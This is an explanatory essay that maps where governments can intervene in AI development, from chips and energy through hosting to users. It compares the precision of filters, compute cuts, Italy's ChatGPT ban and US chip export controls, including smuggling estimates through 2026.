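# Control points in the AI development chain: how interventions on chips, data, talent, energy and model use compare

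## Where in the making and use of AI can governments act?

AI governance consists of the laws, policies, institutions and norms through which governments and companies steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it works through control points, the places in that process where a person or organization can permit, refuse, limit or observe what happens. For example, a government can forbid a chipmaker to sell to a particular country, require a developer to test a system before releasing it, or prosecute someone who used a chatbot to commit fraud. Control points close to the inputs (chips, data, people and electricity) are called upstream, and those close to the use of a finished system are called downstream.

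*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), written for the Institute for Law & AI, cites a count of more than 1,200 AI bills that American state legislators introduced in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. The press calls them all "AI legislation", though some concern deepfakes and others biased hiring software. The paper also repeats a common rule of thumb that upstream interventions are blunt and downstream ones more precise. Testing that rule requires measuring how much harmful and how much harmless activity each intervention affects, which first requires knowing what the control points are and who operates at each.

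### Training, weights and compute

Most current AI systems use a neural network, a very large mathematical formula full of adjustable numbers called weights. Software sets the weights during training. It runs data through the model, compares the output with the correct one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Ben Buchanan, who later advised the Biden White House on AI, used OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 as his example in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). OpenAI's engineers gathered almost a trillion words, filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text, and trained a model with around 175 billion weights to predict which word comes next.

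Compute is the computing power that all this takes. Researchers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single piece of arithmetic such as a multiplication. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists factors that affect the total for a training run, including the number of weights, the amount of data and how many times the model goes over it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used both a total and a speed, which are easy to confuse. Companies had to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for models that learn mainly from biological sequence data) and report any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would need a million seconds, a little under twelve days, to reach 10²⁶ operations. Real clusters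 would take longer because they run below their rated speed.

This kind of line, above which legal duties begin, is called a compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold, at 10²⁵ operations. *Governance Targets*, a textbook chapter on where to intervene in AI development, lists risk assessments and safety measures among the duties that follow.

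After the main training run, a developer usually fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples so that it follows instructions, for example, or drafts contracts. Fine-tuning typically takes far less compute than the main run, so people who could never afford to train a large model from scratch may well be able to alter one if they have its weights.

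Training a model is expensive, but the resulting weights are files that anyone can easily copy once they are released. Some developers keep the files on servers they control and sell access to the model. Others publish them as open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and fine-tune on their own machines. Brackett (2026) reports in *Supply chain*, an Atlantic Council issue brief, that in 2025 downloads of Chinese models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, overtook downloads of American ones.

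Inference is running a trained model to answer a question or carry out a task. A single answer takes a tiny fraction of the compute used in training, but a popular service answers millions of people, and Sastry and colleagues judge that most AI compute already goes to inference. They cite an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90 percent of its workload. A rule that counts only training compute therefore misses most of the world's AI computing.

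### From chip to user

*The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) traces ChatGPT's suppliers. The Dutch firm ASML is the only company that makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses them to manufacture chips that the American firm NVIDIA designs. Microsoft used NVIDIA's chips to build a supercomputer specially for OpenAI, which trained ChatGPT on it.

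Chips supply the compute, and very few companies make them. Curl and Rozenshtein put NVIDIA's share of AI chip design at 80 to 95 percent and TSMC's share of advanced manufacturing at about 90 percent. The best-known intervention is the American export control of October 2022, which prohibited selling Chinese organisations the chips most relevant to AI. The US government has revised it several times, and in early 2026 it approved licensed exports of one advanced NVIDIA chip, the H200, to China.

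The chips then need a building, cooling and a lot of electricity. According to *Governance Targets*, the most worrying training runs often draw hundreds of megawatts, roughly the output of a mid-sized power station. Utilities and grid operators control the electricity supply, local authorities grant permission to build, and data-centre companies control the sites. Because a load of that size is hard to hide, researchers have proposed monitoring electricity use for signs of large training runs.

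Models learn from data. Some of it is copied in bulk from the web, some comes from platforms that own or have rights to what their users upload, and some comes from labelling companies such as Scale AI, which pay people to write or grade examples. In Illinois, the Biometric Information Privacy Act restricts this collection by requiring companies to get a person's consent before collecting data such as face scans. Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photographs from sites like Facebook to build a face-recognition service, reached a $50 million settlement in a suit that relied partly on that act.

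Researchers and engineers design the model, prepare the data and run the training. Most work for companies, and Sastry and colleagues note that many professors have moved to industry, in part because universities cannot match its computing power. Immigration policy is the most obvious way for governments to affect the supply of these workers. Brookings' *Trump's immigration policies may threaten American AI leadership* contrasts Biden's executive order on AI, which listed attracting the world's AI talent as a priority, with Trump's, which did not mention loosening immigration restrictions.

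Model developers train the models, and the most prominent in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. California's SB 53 allows the state's attorney general to sue a developer for up to $1 million if it fails to report a safety incident or follow its own safety framework.

The developer controls the finished weights until it publishes them, after which anyone can hold a copy. Most interventions at this point are still proposals. Brackett wants companies and policymakers to develop risk assessments for open models that cover later fine-tuning as well as release. She also urges the American government to carry out the evaluations of Chinese open models that its AI Action Plan calls for.

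Someone also has to host the model, which means keeping it running on servers that customers can reach. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own about two thirds of the world's cloud computing capacity. The oldest proposal for government action here is the know-your-customer check, which would require cloud providers to establish who is renting their machines. A US executive order that Trump issued in 2021 began the effort to impose this requirement, and Biden's 2023 order added reporting duties specific to AI.

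Applications are products built on a model for a particular purpose, such as chatbots, coding assistants and software that screens job applicants. The companies that offer them may not have trained the underlying model. Illinois regulated applications in August 2025, when it prohibited AI therapy chatbots.

Users are the last control point, and they range from a bank's loan department to a teenager with a phone. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish AI-generated intimate images of a person without consent. It also applies at a second control point, online platforms, by requiring them to remove such images when notified.

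### Two maps

Buchanan summarized the technology in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He calls computing power, algorithms and data the AI triad, where "algorithms" covers both the design of the network and the procedure for training it. He was writing for policymakers who needed to understand why AI was advancing, and the triad explains that well. It is less useful to someone deciding where to legislate, because it doesn't cover what happens after training. The three ingredients explain how GPT-3 came to exist, but not who runs it or what they ask it to do.

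Curl and Rozenshtein instead sort the field by actor, in seven stages:

1. companies that design or make chips
2. cloud companies that rent out computing power
3. suppliers of training data
4. developers who train the models
5. companies that build models into applications and offer them to the public
6. platforms through which an AI system's output takes effect in the world
7. the people and organisations that use AI

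The sixth stage covers online marketplaces, sites for hiring casual workers, and social networks. The owners of these services may have nothing to do with building AI, but the services matter because a language model cannot buy chemicals, hire a courier or reach a mass audience without a service of this kind.

Any numbered order is approximate. Cloud companies are second on this list because developers train models on rented machines, but the same companies also host the finished models, so they belong later in the list too. Model weights have no stage of their own. They pass from the fourth stage to the fifth or, if the developer publishes them, to everyone.

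Neither map lists talent or energy as a separate entry. Talent is missing partly because of how the maps are drawn, since every part of the triad depends on people. Sastry and colleagues add human capital to their version as something that all three inputs require. CSET, which published Buchanan's paper, describes the foundations of AI on its website as "talent, data and computational power", listing talent where he listed algorithms. That substitution makes sense for a lawmaker, because customs controls can't stop an algorithm from spreading once it is published, whereas the people likely to think of the next one have employers, contracts and visas that the law can regulate.

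The origin of the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, is another reason to treat people as a separate control point. The researchers who invented it had about as much data and compute as others already had, so restricting chips or data would probably not have prevented it. American export controls already cover personnel who support advanced chips and chipmaking, as well as the hardware itself.

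Curl and Rozenshtein mention energy only as a way to detect data centres, which use so much power that outsiders can spot them. They consider harms from using AI but not the environmental harm of making it, which may be why they don't treat the power supply as a separate stage. Muldoon and colleagues start instead from the harms of making AI. Their map has four spheres (infrastructure, preparation, deployment and electronic waste) and includes the mines that supply minerals for chips. NVIDIA, for example, obtained tantalum, tin and gold from 259 companies.

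Electricity deserves its own entry among the control points because it has different owners from chips and falls under different laws. A utility or a planning board can delay a data centre even if its operator already has every chip it ordered. According to the summary of ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, a podcast interview from late 2025, America's lead in compute depends on building more energy capacity.

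### Roles and companies

Each stage is a kind of work, and one company can do several. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of Google, which rents out computing through Google Cloud, holds data through YouTube, develops models at Google DeepMind and offers the Gemini chatbot to the public. They also list Google among the main designers of AI chips, so it works at five of the seven stages.

Lawmakers have to decide whether a rule should apply to a role in the AI development chain or to a named company. A know-your-customer duty applies to anyone who rents out computing power, so it would bind Google only in that role. An export blacklist names a company and restricts what others may sell to it, whatever the goods are for.

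Curl and Rozenshtein recommend regulating by role. I think that is the better default, but roles can be hard to define. In their discussion of data suppliers, a narrow definition would miss web scrapers, while a broad one would burden Wikipedia and individual bloggers. One company can also fill several roles. Google, Meta and Amazon own the machines they train on, so a check on outside customers would not cover the models these companies train themselves. Naming the companies to be regulated avoids both problems, but a new firm is not covered until an official adds it to the list.

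| Control point | Who holds it | Typical interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | NVIDIA and a few other designers; TSMC; ASML | Export controls; proposed monitoring features on the chip |
| Electricity and sites | Utilities, grid operators, planning authorities, data-centre companies | Building permits and grid connections; proposed monitoring of power use |
| Data | Web scrapers, platforms, data brokers, labelling companies | Consent rules; deletion rights; proposed collective licences |
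| Researchers | The people themselves; their employers; universities | Immigration rules; export controls on technical support |
| Training | Model developers | Compute thresholds; safety tests; incident reports |
| Finished weights | The developer, or anyone once the weights are public | Decisions on publication; proposed risk assessments for open models |
| Hosting | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and smaller cloud companies; anyone who runs an open-weight model | Proposed know-your-customer checks; suspension of access |
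| Applications and platforms | Chatbot and software companies; marketplaces; social networks | Sector rules; bans on particular uses; age limits; removal duties |
| Users | Businesses, public bodies, individuals | Criminal and civil liability; human oversight of automated decisions |

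## What makes an intervention broad or precise?

People who call upstream interventions blunt usually mean either that the interventions affect many people or that they can't separate harmful activity from ordinary activity. These often go together, but not always. For example, airport security screens every passenger but turns away very few, while a police raid on the wrong house affects only one family but misses its target.

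Five measures keep such cases apart:

- Breadth is the share of all activity, harmful or not, that an intervention touches.
- Reach is the share of the harmful activity that it stops.
- Precision is the share of what it stops that was in fact harmful.
- Collateral rate is the share of legitimate activity that it stops.
- Leakage is the share of the targeted activity that escapes by moving elsewhere, switching to a substitute or evading the control.

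An intervention's reach is the share of harmful AI uses that it stops, and its precision is the share of the uses it stops that are harmful. A measure that halted all use of AI would have perfect reach but very low precision, because most of the uses it stopped would be harmless.

### A filter and a cut in computing

Suppose people send 10 million requests to AI models, and 100 are harmful. A filter catches 99 percent of the harmful requests and wrongly stops 0.1 percent of the rest. It therefore stops 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones. Its reach is 99 percent and its collateral rate is 0.1 percent, but its precision is about 1 percent, because only 99 of the roughly 10,100 requests it stops are harmful.

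If a government instead cut all computing capacity by 10 percent and the loss fell evenly on every kind of request, the cut would stop 10 harmful requests and about a million legitimate ones.

| | Filter | Filter, if 30% of harmful requests move elsewhere | 10% cut in computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 99 | about 69 | 10 |
| Legitimate requests stopped | about 10,000 | about 10,000 | about 1,000,000 |
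| Breadth | 100% | almost 100% | 10% |
| Reach | 99% | about 69% | 10% |
| Precision | about 1% | about 0.7% | 0.001% |
| Collateral rate | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Leakage | none | 30% | none |

The filter has to read every request to find the harmful ones, so its breadth is 100 percent, ten times that of the cut. Yet it stops far more harm and far less legitimate activity than the cut does. Reading everyone's requests also reduces privacy, and reach, precision and collateral rate don't measure that loss.

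A precision of 1 percent sounds like the mark of a bad filter, but it mostly reflects how rare harmful requests are. In this example there are 99,999 legitimate requests for every harmful one, so even a tiny error rate produces a lot of mistakes. The general relation is:

legitimate requests stopped per harmful request stopped = (legitimate requests ÷ harmful requests) × (collateral rate ÷ reach)

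For the filter this comes to 99,999 × 0.001 ÷ 0.99, or about 101. Only the collateral rate and the reach describe the filter itself, since precision also depends on how common harmful requests are. If a company ran the same filter on traffic in which one request in a hundred was harmful, perhaps from accounts it already suspected, precision would rise to about 91 percent.

Leakage lowers both the filter's reach and its precision. If 30 of the 100 harmful requests move to models without the filter, it can catch only 99 percent of the remaining 70, so its reach falls to about 69 percent. Ordinary users have little reason to move, so the 10,000 mistakes remain and precision falls. The 30 lost requests may also matter more than the 70 that stay, because the people who take the trouble to move are probably more determined. Curl and Rozenshtein similarly warn that in markets that are easy to enter,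 rules that bind only established firms may push activity towards less scrupulous providers.

The assumption that a cut would affect all requests evenly is a simplification. A real shortage of computing would raise prices, and the users least willing to pay would stop sending requests. A successful fraudster might well keep paying while a student gave up.

### Weighing misuse against use

Almost every attempt to prevent misuse of AI also hinders some good use. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and suggests estimating it by multiplying two ratios.

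The Value Ratio compares the total harm from misuse with the total value of legitimate use. Each total depends on the number of cases and their average harm or value. The Targetedness Ratio compares the intervention's effect on misuse with its effect on legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell's formula for this ratio is the inverse of their prose definition. The formula, in which a higher number is better, fits the rest of their argument.

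The Targetedness Ratio has two parts. The first is the chance that the intervention picks out a misuse divided by the chance that it picks out a legitimate use, or reach divided by collateral rate. This is 990 for the filter above and 1 for the cut in computing, which means the cut is no better than chance at finding misuse. Real tools can fall far short of 990. An early OpenAI detector of AI-written text, which Anderljung and Hazell cite, had a true positive rate of 26 percent and a false positive rate of 9 percent, a ratio of about three.

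The other part compares the share of harm the intervention removes from the misuses it affects with the share of value it removes from the legitimate uses it affects. In the worked example, each intervention removes all the harm and all the value from the uses it affects, so this part equals 1. The filter is then worthwhile if the average harmful request does more than about 101 times as much damage as the average legitimate request does good. For the cut in computing, the ratio must be more than about 100,000.

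Low precision alone doesn't settle whether an intervention is a good idea, because the misuse it prevents may be harmful enough to exceed those thresholds. A spam message probably doesn't do 101 times as much harm as an ordinary request does good. Real help with a chemical weapon could exceed either threshold. Anderljung and Hazell would restrict a capability when the potential harm is high, other interventions are insufficient and there is a targeted way to do it. They give nuclear weapons as an example of a harm that later measures handle badly. Defending against a nuclear strike is very difficult and threatening retaliation to deter one risks escalation, so states try to limit who has the weapons.

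An intervention can also apply to every use of a model and take very little away from honest users. The owner of an image generator could put an invisible watermark in every picture it produces. The watermark would have a breadth of 100 percent and a collateral rate near zero, because honest users would lose almost nothing. But it prevents harm only if somebody downstream looks for it and acts. A social network, for example, could use it to find AI-generated images and label them, or remove those that break its rules.

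### Why upstream controls tend to be blunter

Curl and Rozenshtein start from the fact that the inputs to AI are general-purpose. The same chips can serve medical research, climate modelling, surveillance and weapons development, and the seller can't remove only the harmful uses, so restricting sales constrains all four.

They add that many harms depend on context, so nobody can recognise them without knowing who uses an output and for what. A model's detailed knowledge of virology could help someone develop a vaccine or a weapon. A fabricated video of a politician may be satire or misinformation, depending on how people share it and what viewers take it to be.

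The last premise is that this context becomes visible only downstream. A company that offers an AI product can see how people use it, and a platform can see what they publish or buy, but a chip manufacturer can see neither. So an upstream intervention against a context-dependent harm must restrict harmless uses along with harmful ones, whereas a downstream one can prohibit a particular use. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a platform that forbids people to make political advertisements with its AI tools but allows other political speech.

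Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, apply the point about context to the model itself. Their example is phishing emails, which trick the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline, while the malicious part is in the web page or attachment, which the model has no access to. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore have to refuse to write all emails. A model also cannot determine whether a question is somebody's homework.

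Narayanan and Kapoor's argument implies that the useful context is further down the chain than the rule of thumb suggests. A running chatbot is already far downstream of the chip factory, but it still lacks the context to judge many requests. So they want most defences to be where attackers use the output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

They allow for some exceptions. AI-generated child sexual abuse material is harmful whoever asks for it and whatever they do with it, so a developer can train a model to refuse such requests without losing any legitimate use. They also give the example of text that a model has memorised from copyrighted works. In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) objects on similar grounds that their title is too sweeping. He argues that intervening on the model sometimes makes sense, and that the best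 point to intervene varies from case to case.

Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed intimate images made without consent as an exception too. They withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person shown has consented, so it could refuse these images only by refusing all intimate images. They still consider a blanket refusal of nudes worthwhile, unlike a blanket refusal of emails. In the terms of the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, refusing all nudes is poorly targeted but sacrifices uses of comparatively little value. People who make lawful adult art might dispute that value judgement.

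### The cost of seeing context

Curl and Rozenshtein concede that precise downstream interventions often depend on someone monitoring and evaluating specific uses. This may be impractical at scale and may require concentrating control among a few actors. It also shifts enforcement to companies that may have neither the resources nor the incentive to do it well. When an open-weight model runs on a user's own machine, there may be no company that can monitor its use.

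British policy shows the same difficulty. Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, explains that the UK relies largely on sector regulators, such as those for medicines or data protection, because the government judges them best placed to understand context. But a small business that finds a fault in the model underlying its AI product may lack the access or technical ability to fix it, and so have to ask a supplier further up the chain.

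*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) also covers the many firms and individuals who fine-tune or otherwise modify other people's models. They range from hobbyists to large corporations all over the world, and their number is growing. A duty on all of them would burden many who pose no particular risk, so Williams and colleagues suggest criteria that would limit it to those likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. Putting the duty on the original developer instead would mean fewer companies to supervise, but that developer might forbid harmless modifications as well.

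Verifying who users are beforehand can reduce the need for monitoring. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that models refuse ambiguous requests by default and let people unlock particular subjects by proving their credentials. Software would sort each answer into a category, and a question about a virus's surface proteins, for instance, might require biosafety certification. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a similar system for computer security, with levels ranging from basic registration to a full know-your-customer check. Some risk would remain, as the paper acknowledges, because credentials are weaker evidence of a user's intentions than of their profession.

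An account's history can also supply context. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that an analyst reviewing hundreds of requests from one account has much more information than software judging each request as it arrives. The analyst may also have evidence of an actual attack, such as a disinformation campaign that used the model's output. Because this review happens after the model has answered, it cannot take back those answers, but it can lead to a suspended account or a prosecution, both of which may deter others.

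### A national ban and a refused buyer

Italy has tried a broad intervention far downstream in the AI development chain. On 1 April 2023, its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT nationwide. According to Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, the authority argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting and storing personal data on a mass scale to train its models. Brown lists its demands, which included privacy notices, tools for people to exercise their data rights and better protection for children. The authority lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded.

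For those four weeks the ban applied equally to a fraudster's letter and a pupil's essay, so it could be no more precise against harmful requests than the cut in computing. The authority's aim, however, was to change how OpenAI handled data, not to filter requests. It used access to a whole national market as leverage, and OpenAI responded within a month.

Two studies have tried to measure how the ban affected Italian programmers, using records from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. Italian developers' productivity, measured by new projects and code contributions, fell by 6.4 percent relative to the other countries. Their acquisition of new skills, measured by the programming languages they used, fell by 8.4 percent.

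Kreitmeir and Raschky studied over 36,000 users in Italy, Austria, France and Spain, but only over the four working days before Italy's ChatGPT ban and the four after it began. They found no systematic change in the total output of experienced developers, though these developers did slightly less routine work, such as resolving reported issues. Less experienced developers were about 10 percent more likely than expected to produce any output on the first two working days of the ban.

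The results conflict most over beginners, since Bonabi and colleagues found that novices gained the most productivity from having ChatGPT. The longer study is probably the better guide to the harm from a month-long ban, because software projects move through cycles of design, coding and testing that four days can't capture. But a longer comparison also leaves more time for unrelated differences between the countries to affect the result.

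In both studies the loss looks small for a ban meant to stop all use of the product. One reason is that the figures are averages for all the developers in the sample, including any who had never used ChatGPT. Another is that developers could still use GitHub's own coding assistant and the rival chatbots Claude and Bard. An intervention with a high collateral rate can therefore cause only modest losses when substitutes are available. But substitutes are just as useful to people with bad intentions, so they also increase leakage. Kreitmeir and Raschky found tentative evidence that Italians soon began getting around the ban. Bonabi and colleagues concluded from their checks that evasion and switching were unlikely to have altered their estimates much.

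Suppose that, at the opposite end of the chain, a government refuses a licence to export chips to one named buyer. The buyer would have used the chips to handle 1,000 of the 10 million requests in the earlier example, 50 of them harmful. The refusal therefore stops 50 harmful requests and 950 legitimate ones, giving it a reach of 50 percent, a precision of 5 percent and a collateral rate of about 0.01 percent. It stops half as many harmful requests as the filter, but its precision is five times higher and its collateral rate about ten times lower.

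Those numbers are invented and depend on the government choosing the right buyer. If it had picked a firm with no harmful requests, the collateral rate would still be about 0.01 percent, but precision and reach would both be zero. A narrow intervention does little damage even when it misses its target, so a low collateral rate doesn't show that it is precise.

Information about the buyer makes the refusal precise, and it can come from outside the chip trade, such as from an intelligence report or a record of past dealings. Governments already use such information upstream, for example in the US Entity List, an export blacklist of foreign organisations. Anderljung and Hazell think many sellers of AI hardware and cloud services probably already check their customers to comply with it.

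### Position and design

Interventions at the same control point can differ widely in breadth. Italy's ban covered a whole country. In 2023 the US Space Force temporarily banned generative AI within its organisation. Illinois's ban on AI therapy chatbots covers one purpose. All three restrict the use of applications, and they differ in breadth because of what their drafters chose to cover.

A designer can also set a restriction early and make it depend on something nobody will know until later. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of commercial drones, whose manufacturers install boundaries called geofences before anyone knows where the drones will fly. If a drone crosses one, it triggers a warning and hovers in place. The proposals for verified access to AI models work similarly. The developer sets the restriction in advance, and a user's credentials determine whether it applies.

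Where a rule applies in the chain still limits how precisely it can be targeted. A chip seller can distinguish between buyers but usually not between uses, since the owner may run the chip for years on whatever they choose. A cloud company keeps control of the machine and can withdraw access at once, which is why researchers cited by Curl and Rozenshtein consider controls on rented computing "more precise" than controls on chip exports. The company running a model can refuse a single request, and an online marketplace can refuse any order for chemicals that follows.

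Careful wording can't overcome that limit. Curl and Rozenshtein mention a bill proposed in Tennessee that would make it a felony to train a language model to comfort people in conversation. The bill targets a specific purpose, but a model that converses well can probably console people whether or not its developer intended it to, so a cautious developer might have to restrict conversation in general.

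The rule of thumb therefore holds best for restrictions that apply to every buyer of a general-purpose input and target a harm that depends on context. How precise these restrictions can be depends largely on their position in the chain, and better drafting will help only a little. The rule is much less reliable when the buyer's identity or an output's content is enough to indicate the harm. A chip seller can act on the buyer's identity, and a model developer on the output's content, without waiting to see what happens downstream. Downstream interventions can be precise, but only if someone gathers the context and writes a rule that depends on it.

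## What do restrictions on chip sales stop, and what gets through?

Governments have restricted chips more than any other input to AI, although a seller usually knows little about what a buyer will do with them. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is an appealing target for restrictions because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is concentrated.

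A cluster for training a leading model is hard to hide because it contains tens of thousands of chips, draws as much electricity as tens of thousands of American households and can fill a building the size of several football fields. Whoever holds a chip can cut off other people's access to it, and two people can't use the same capacity at once, but anyone can easily copy a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Officials can also count chips and measure their speed and memory, whereas they have no good measure of a researcher's skill. Citation counts differ between fields and favour older researchers.

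Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties. No other training input rates high on any of them. Trained models are an output, but their producers are as concentrated as those of compute.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
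| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are the paper's own judgements of how easily a government can find, count and withhold something. They don't cover what people do with it. For example, a satellite photograph may show a data centre, but not which models it runs or whether it runs AI at all.

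The supply chain is narrowest at lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon with light, because only ASML makes the machines that do this with extreme ultraviolet light. TSMC already did about 90 percent of the contract manufacturing of advanced chips in 2020, and Samsung did the rest, according to figures that Sastry and colleagues cite. NVIDIA still dominates chip design, but Google has become a serious rival. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent in computing power to 2 million H100s, the 2022 NVIDIA chips that researchers use as a standard unit. Google and Broadcom are both American, so chip design stays within reach of American law as they grow.

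### American controls since 2022

The controls first targeted individual companies. For example, the US Commerce Department put the Chinese electronics firm Huawei on its export blacklist in 2019. In October 2022 the department began requiring sellers to have a licence to send China any chip above certain performance limits. It tightened and extended these controls in October 2023.

Under a performance limit, chipmakers know exactly what they may still sell, and NVIDIA designed the H20 chip to comply. According to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, before the Commerce Department extended its licence requirement to the H20 in April 2025. The department lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted H20 imports.

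The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 extended the licence requirement for the most advanced chips to the whole world. In May 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. This left some exporters unsure whether an older requirement still applied. Since November 2023, they had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if its data centre was in another country. The bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that they still did. It also let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they already had.

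By then the administration had loosened the rules for China itself. President Trump announced in December 2025 that NVIDIA could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) putting the government's cut at 25 percent of the proceeds. The formal change came on 15 January 2026 in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials had previously worked from a presumption of denial, meaning that they would normally refuse an application. They now judge each case separately if the chip is below set limits on processing performance and memory speed. The H200 qualifies, but NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips do not. The seller must also meet several conditions:

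- Its shipments of the product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of its shipments to customers in the United States.
- The exports may not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment to confirm how powerful the chips are.
- The buyer must check the identity of customers who use the chips remotely, and the seller must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
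- The sale may not breach existing bans on military uses and blacklisted buyers.

The first two conditions protect America's own chip supply, and the third requires a check of the product. Only the last two concern who will use the chips and for what. The presumption of denial remains for more powerful chips and for Chinese companies' data centres outside China.

Reviewing chip sales buyer by buyer should be more precise than banning sales to a whole country, but it requires officials to agree on which buyers are dangerous. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records that a congressional committee chairman released in November. By 11 May, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for the internet company Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The Pentagon now lists both as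 Chinese military companies. A New York Times investigation found that other approved buyers had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of China's military.

None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and NVIDIA later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. The Chinese government was part of the reason. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), NVIDIA told American regulators in August that Beijing had restricted sales of some H200 products to customers in China. So Chinese policy may have been the binding limit on legal sales for part of 2026, and counting the chips that didn't arrive would overstate the effect of the American controls.

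### Controls on the machines that make chips

A ban on finished chips leaves China free to make its own, so the United States and its allies also restrict chipmaking equipment. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines are under export controls. An older technique, immersion lithography, uses deep ultraviolet light and may also be able to produce high-end chips, though much less efficiently. The Netherlands requires export licences for certain immersion machines.

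The proposed MATCH Act would go further. The Senate bill would give American officials 150 days, extendable by up to 90, to persuade allies to adopt comparable restrictions (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). If diplomacy failed and more delay would materially harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict certain foreign-made equipment itself. The bill also covers repairs and software updates at named Chinese factories, so a factory could lose maintenance for machines it already owns.

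The Dutch foreign minister said in November that his government was trying to stop the bill. The opinion piece *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, by Amuse on X, argues that negotiation already works, citing two models of immersion machine whose licensing the Dutch government took over from the United States in 2024 after updating its own controls. The House version of the bill would leave less room for such negotiation because it expressly bars officials from using its waiver to accept allied rules that are weaker in practice.

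As introduced, the AI OVERWATCH Act would require licences for certain finished chips going to China, Russia and other "countries of concern", and notice to Congress before the licences are approved, as already happens with major arms sales, according to Newsmax's *GOP Rift* (2026). Senator Jim Banks put it into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill in July, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. Lau and colleagues describe a revised text that would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. This would reduce officials' discretion over individual buyers.

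In early December 2026 Congress had yet to settle the final defence bill. The Senate version contained the OVERWATCH Act, the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, an anti-smuggling measure. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reports that the White House had proposed wording for the OVERWATCH Act and commented on the MATCH Act, but had endorsed neither. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, who put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass as high as 65 percent. In 2025 the Senate passed another chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, but negotiators dropped it from that year's defence bill when the White House objected.

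### How many chips get through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips with the computing power of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's total compute and 3 percent of the world's, or roughly as much as the American developer xAI had at the time. The estimate's 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

The figure combines two estimates. For the first, Epoch starts with the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents reported in indictments and press investigations, lowers that number to account for allegations that may be false or overstated, then raises it to account for undetected smuggling. This gives a median of about 530,000. For the second, Epoch multiplies the number of sellers in China by what each one sells in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gives about 700,000.

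Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch estimates that 10 to 80 percent of it has been detected, with a median of 25 percent. That estimate rests partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling.

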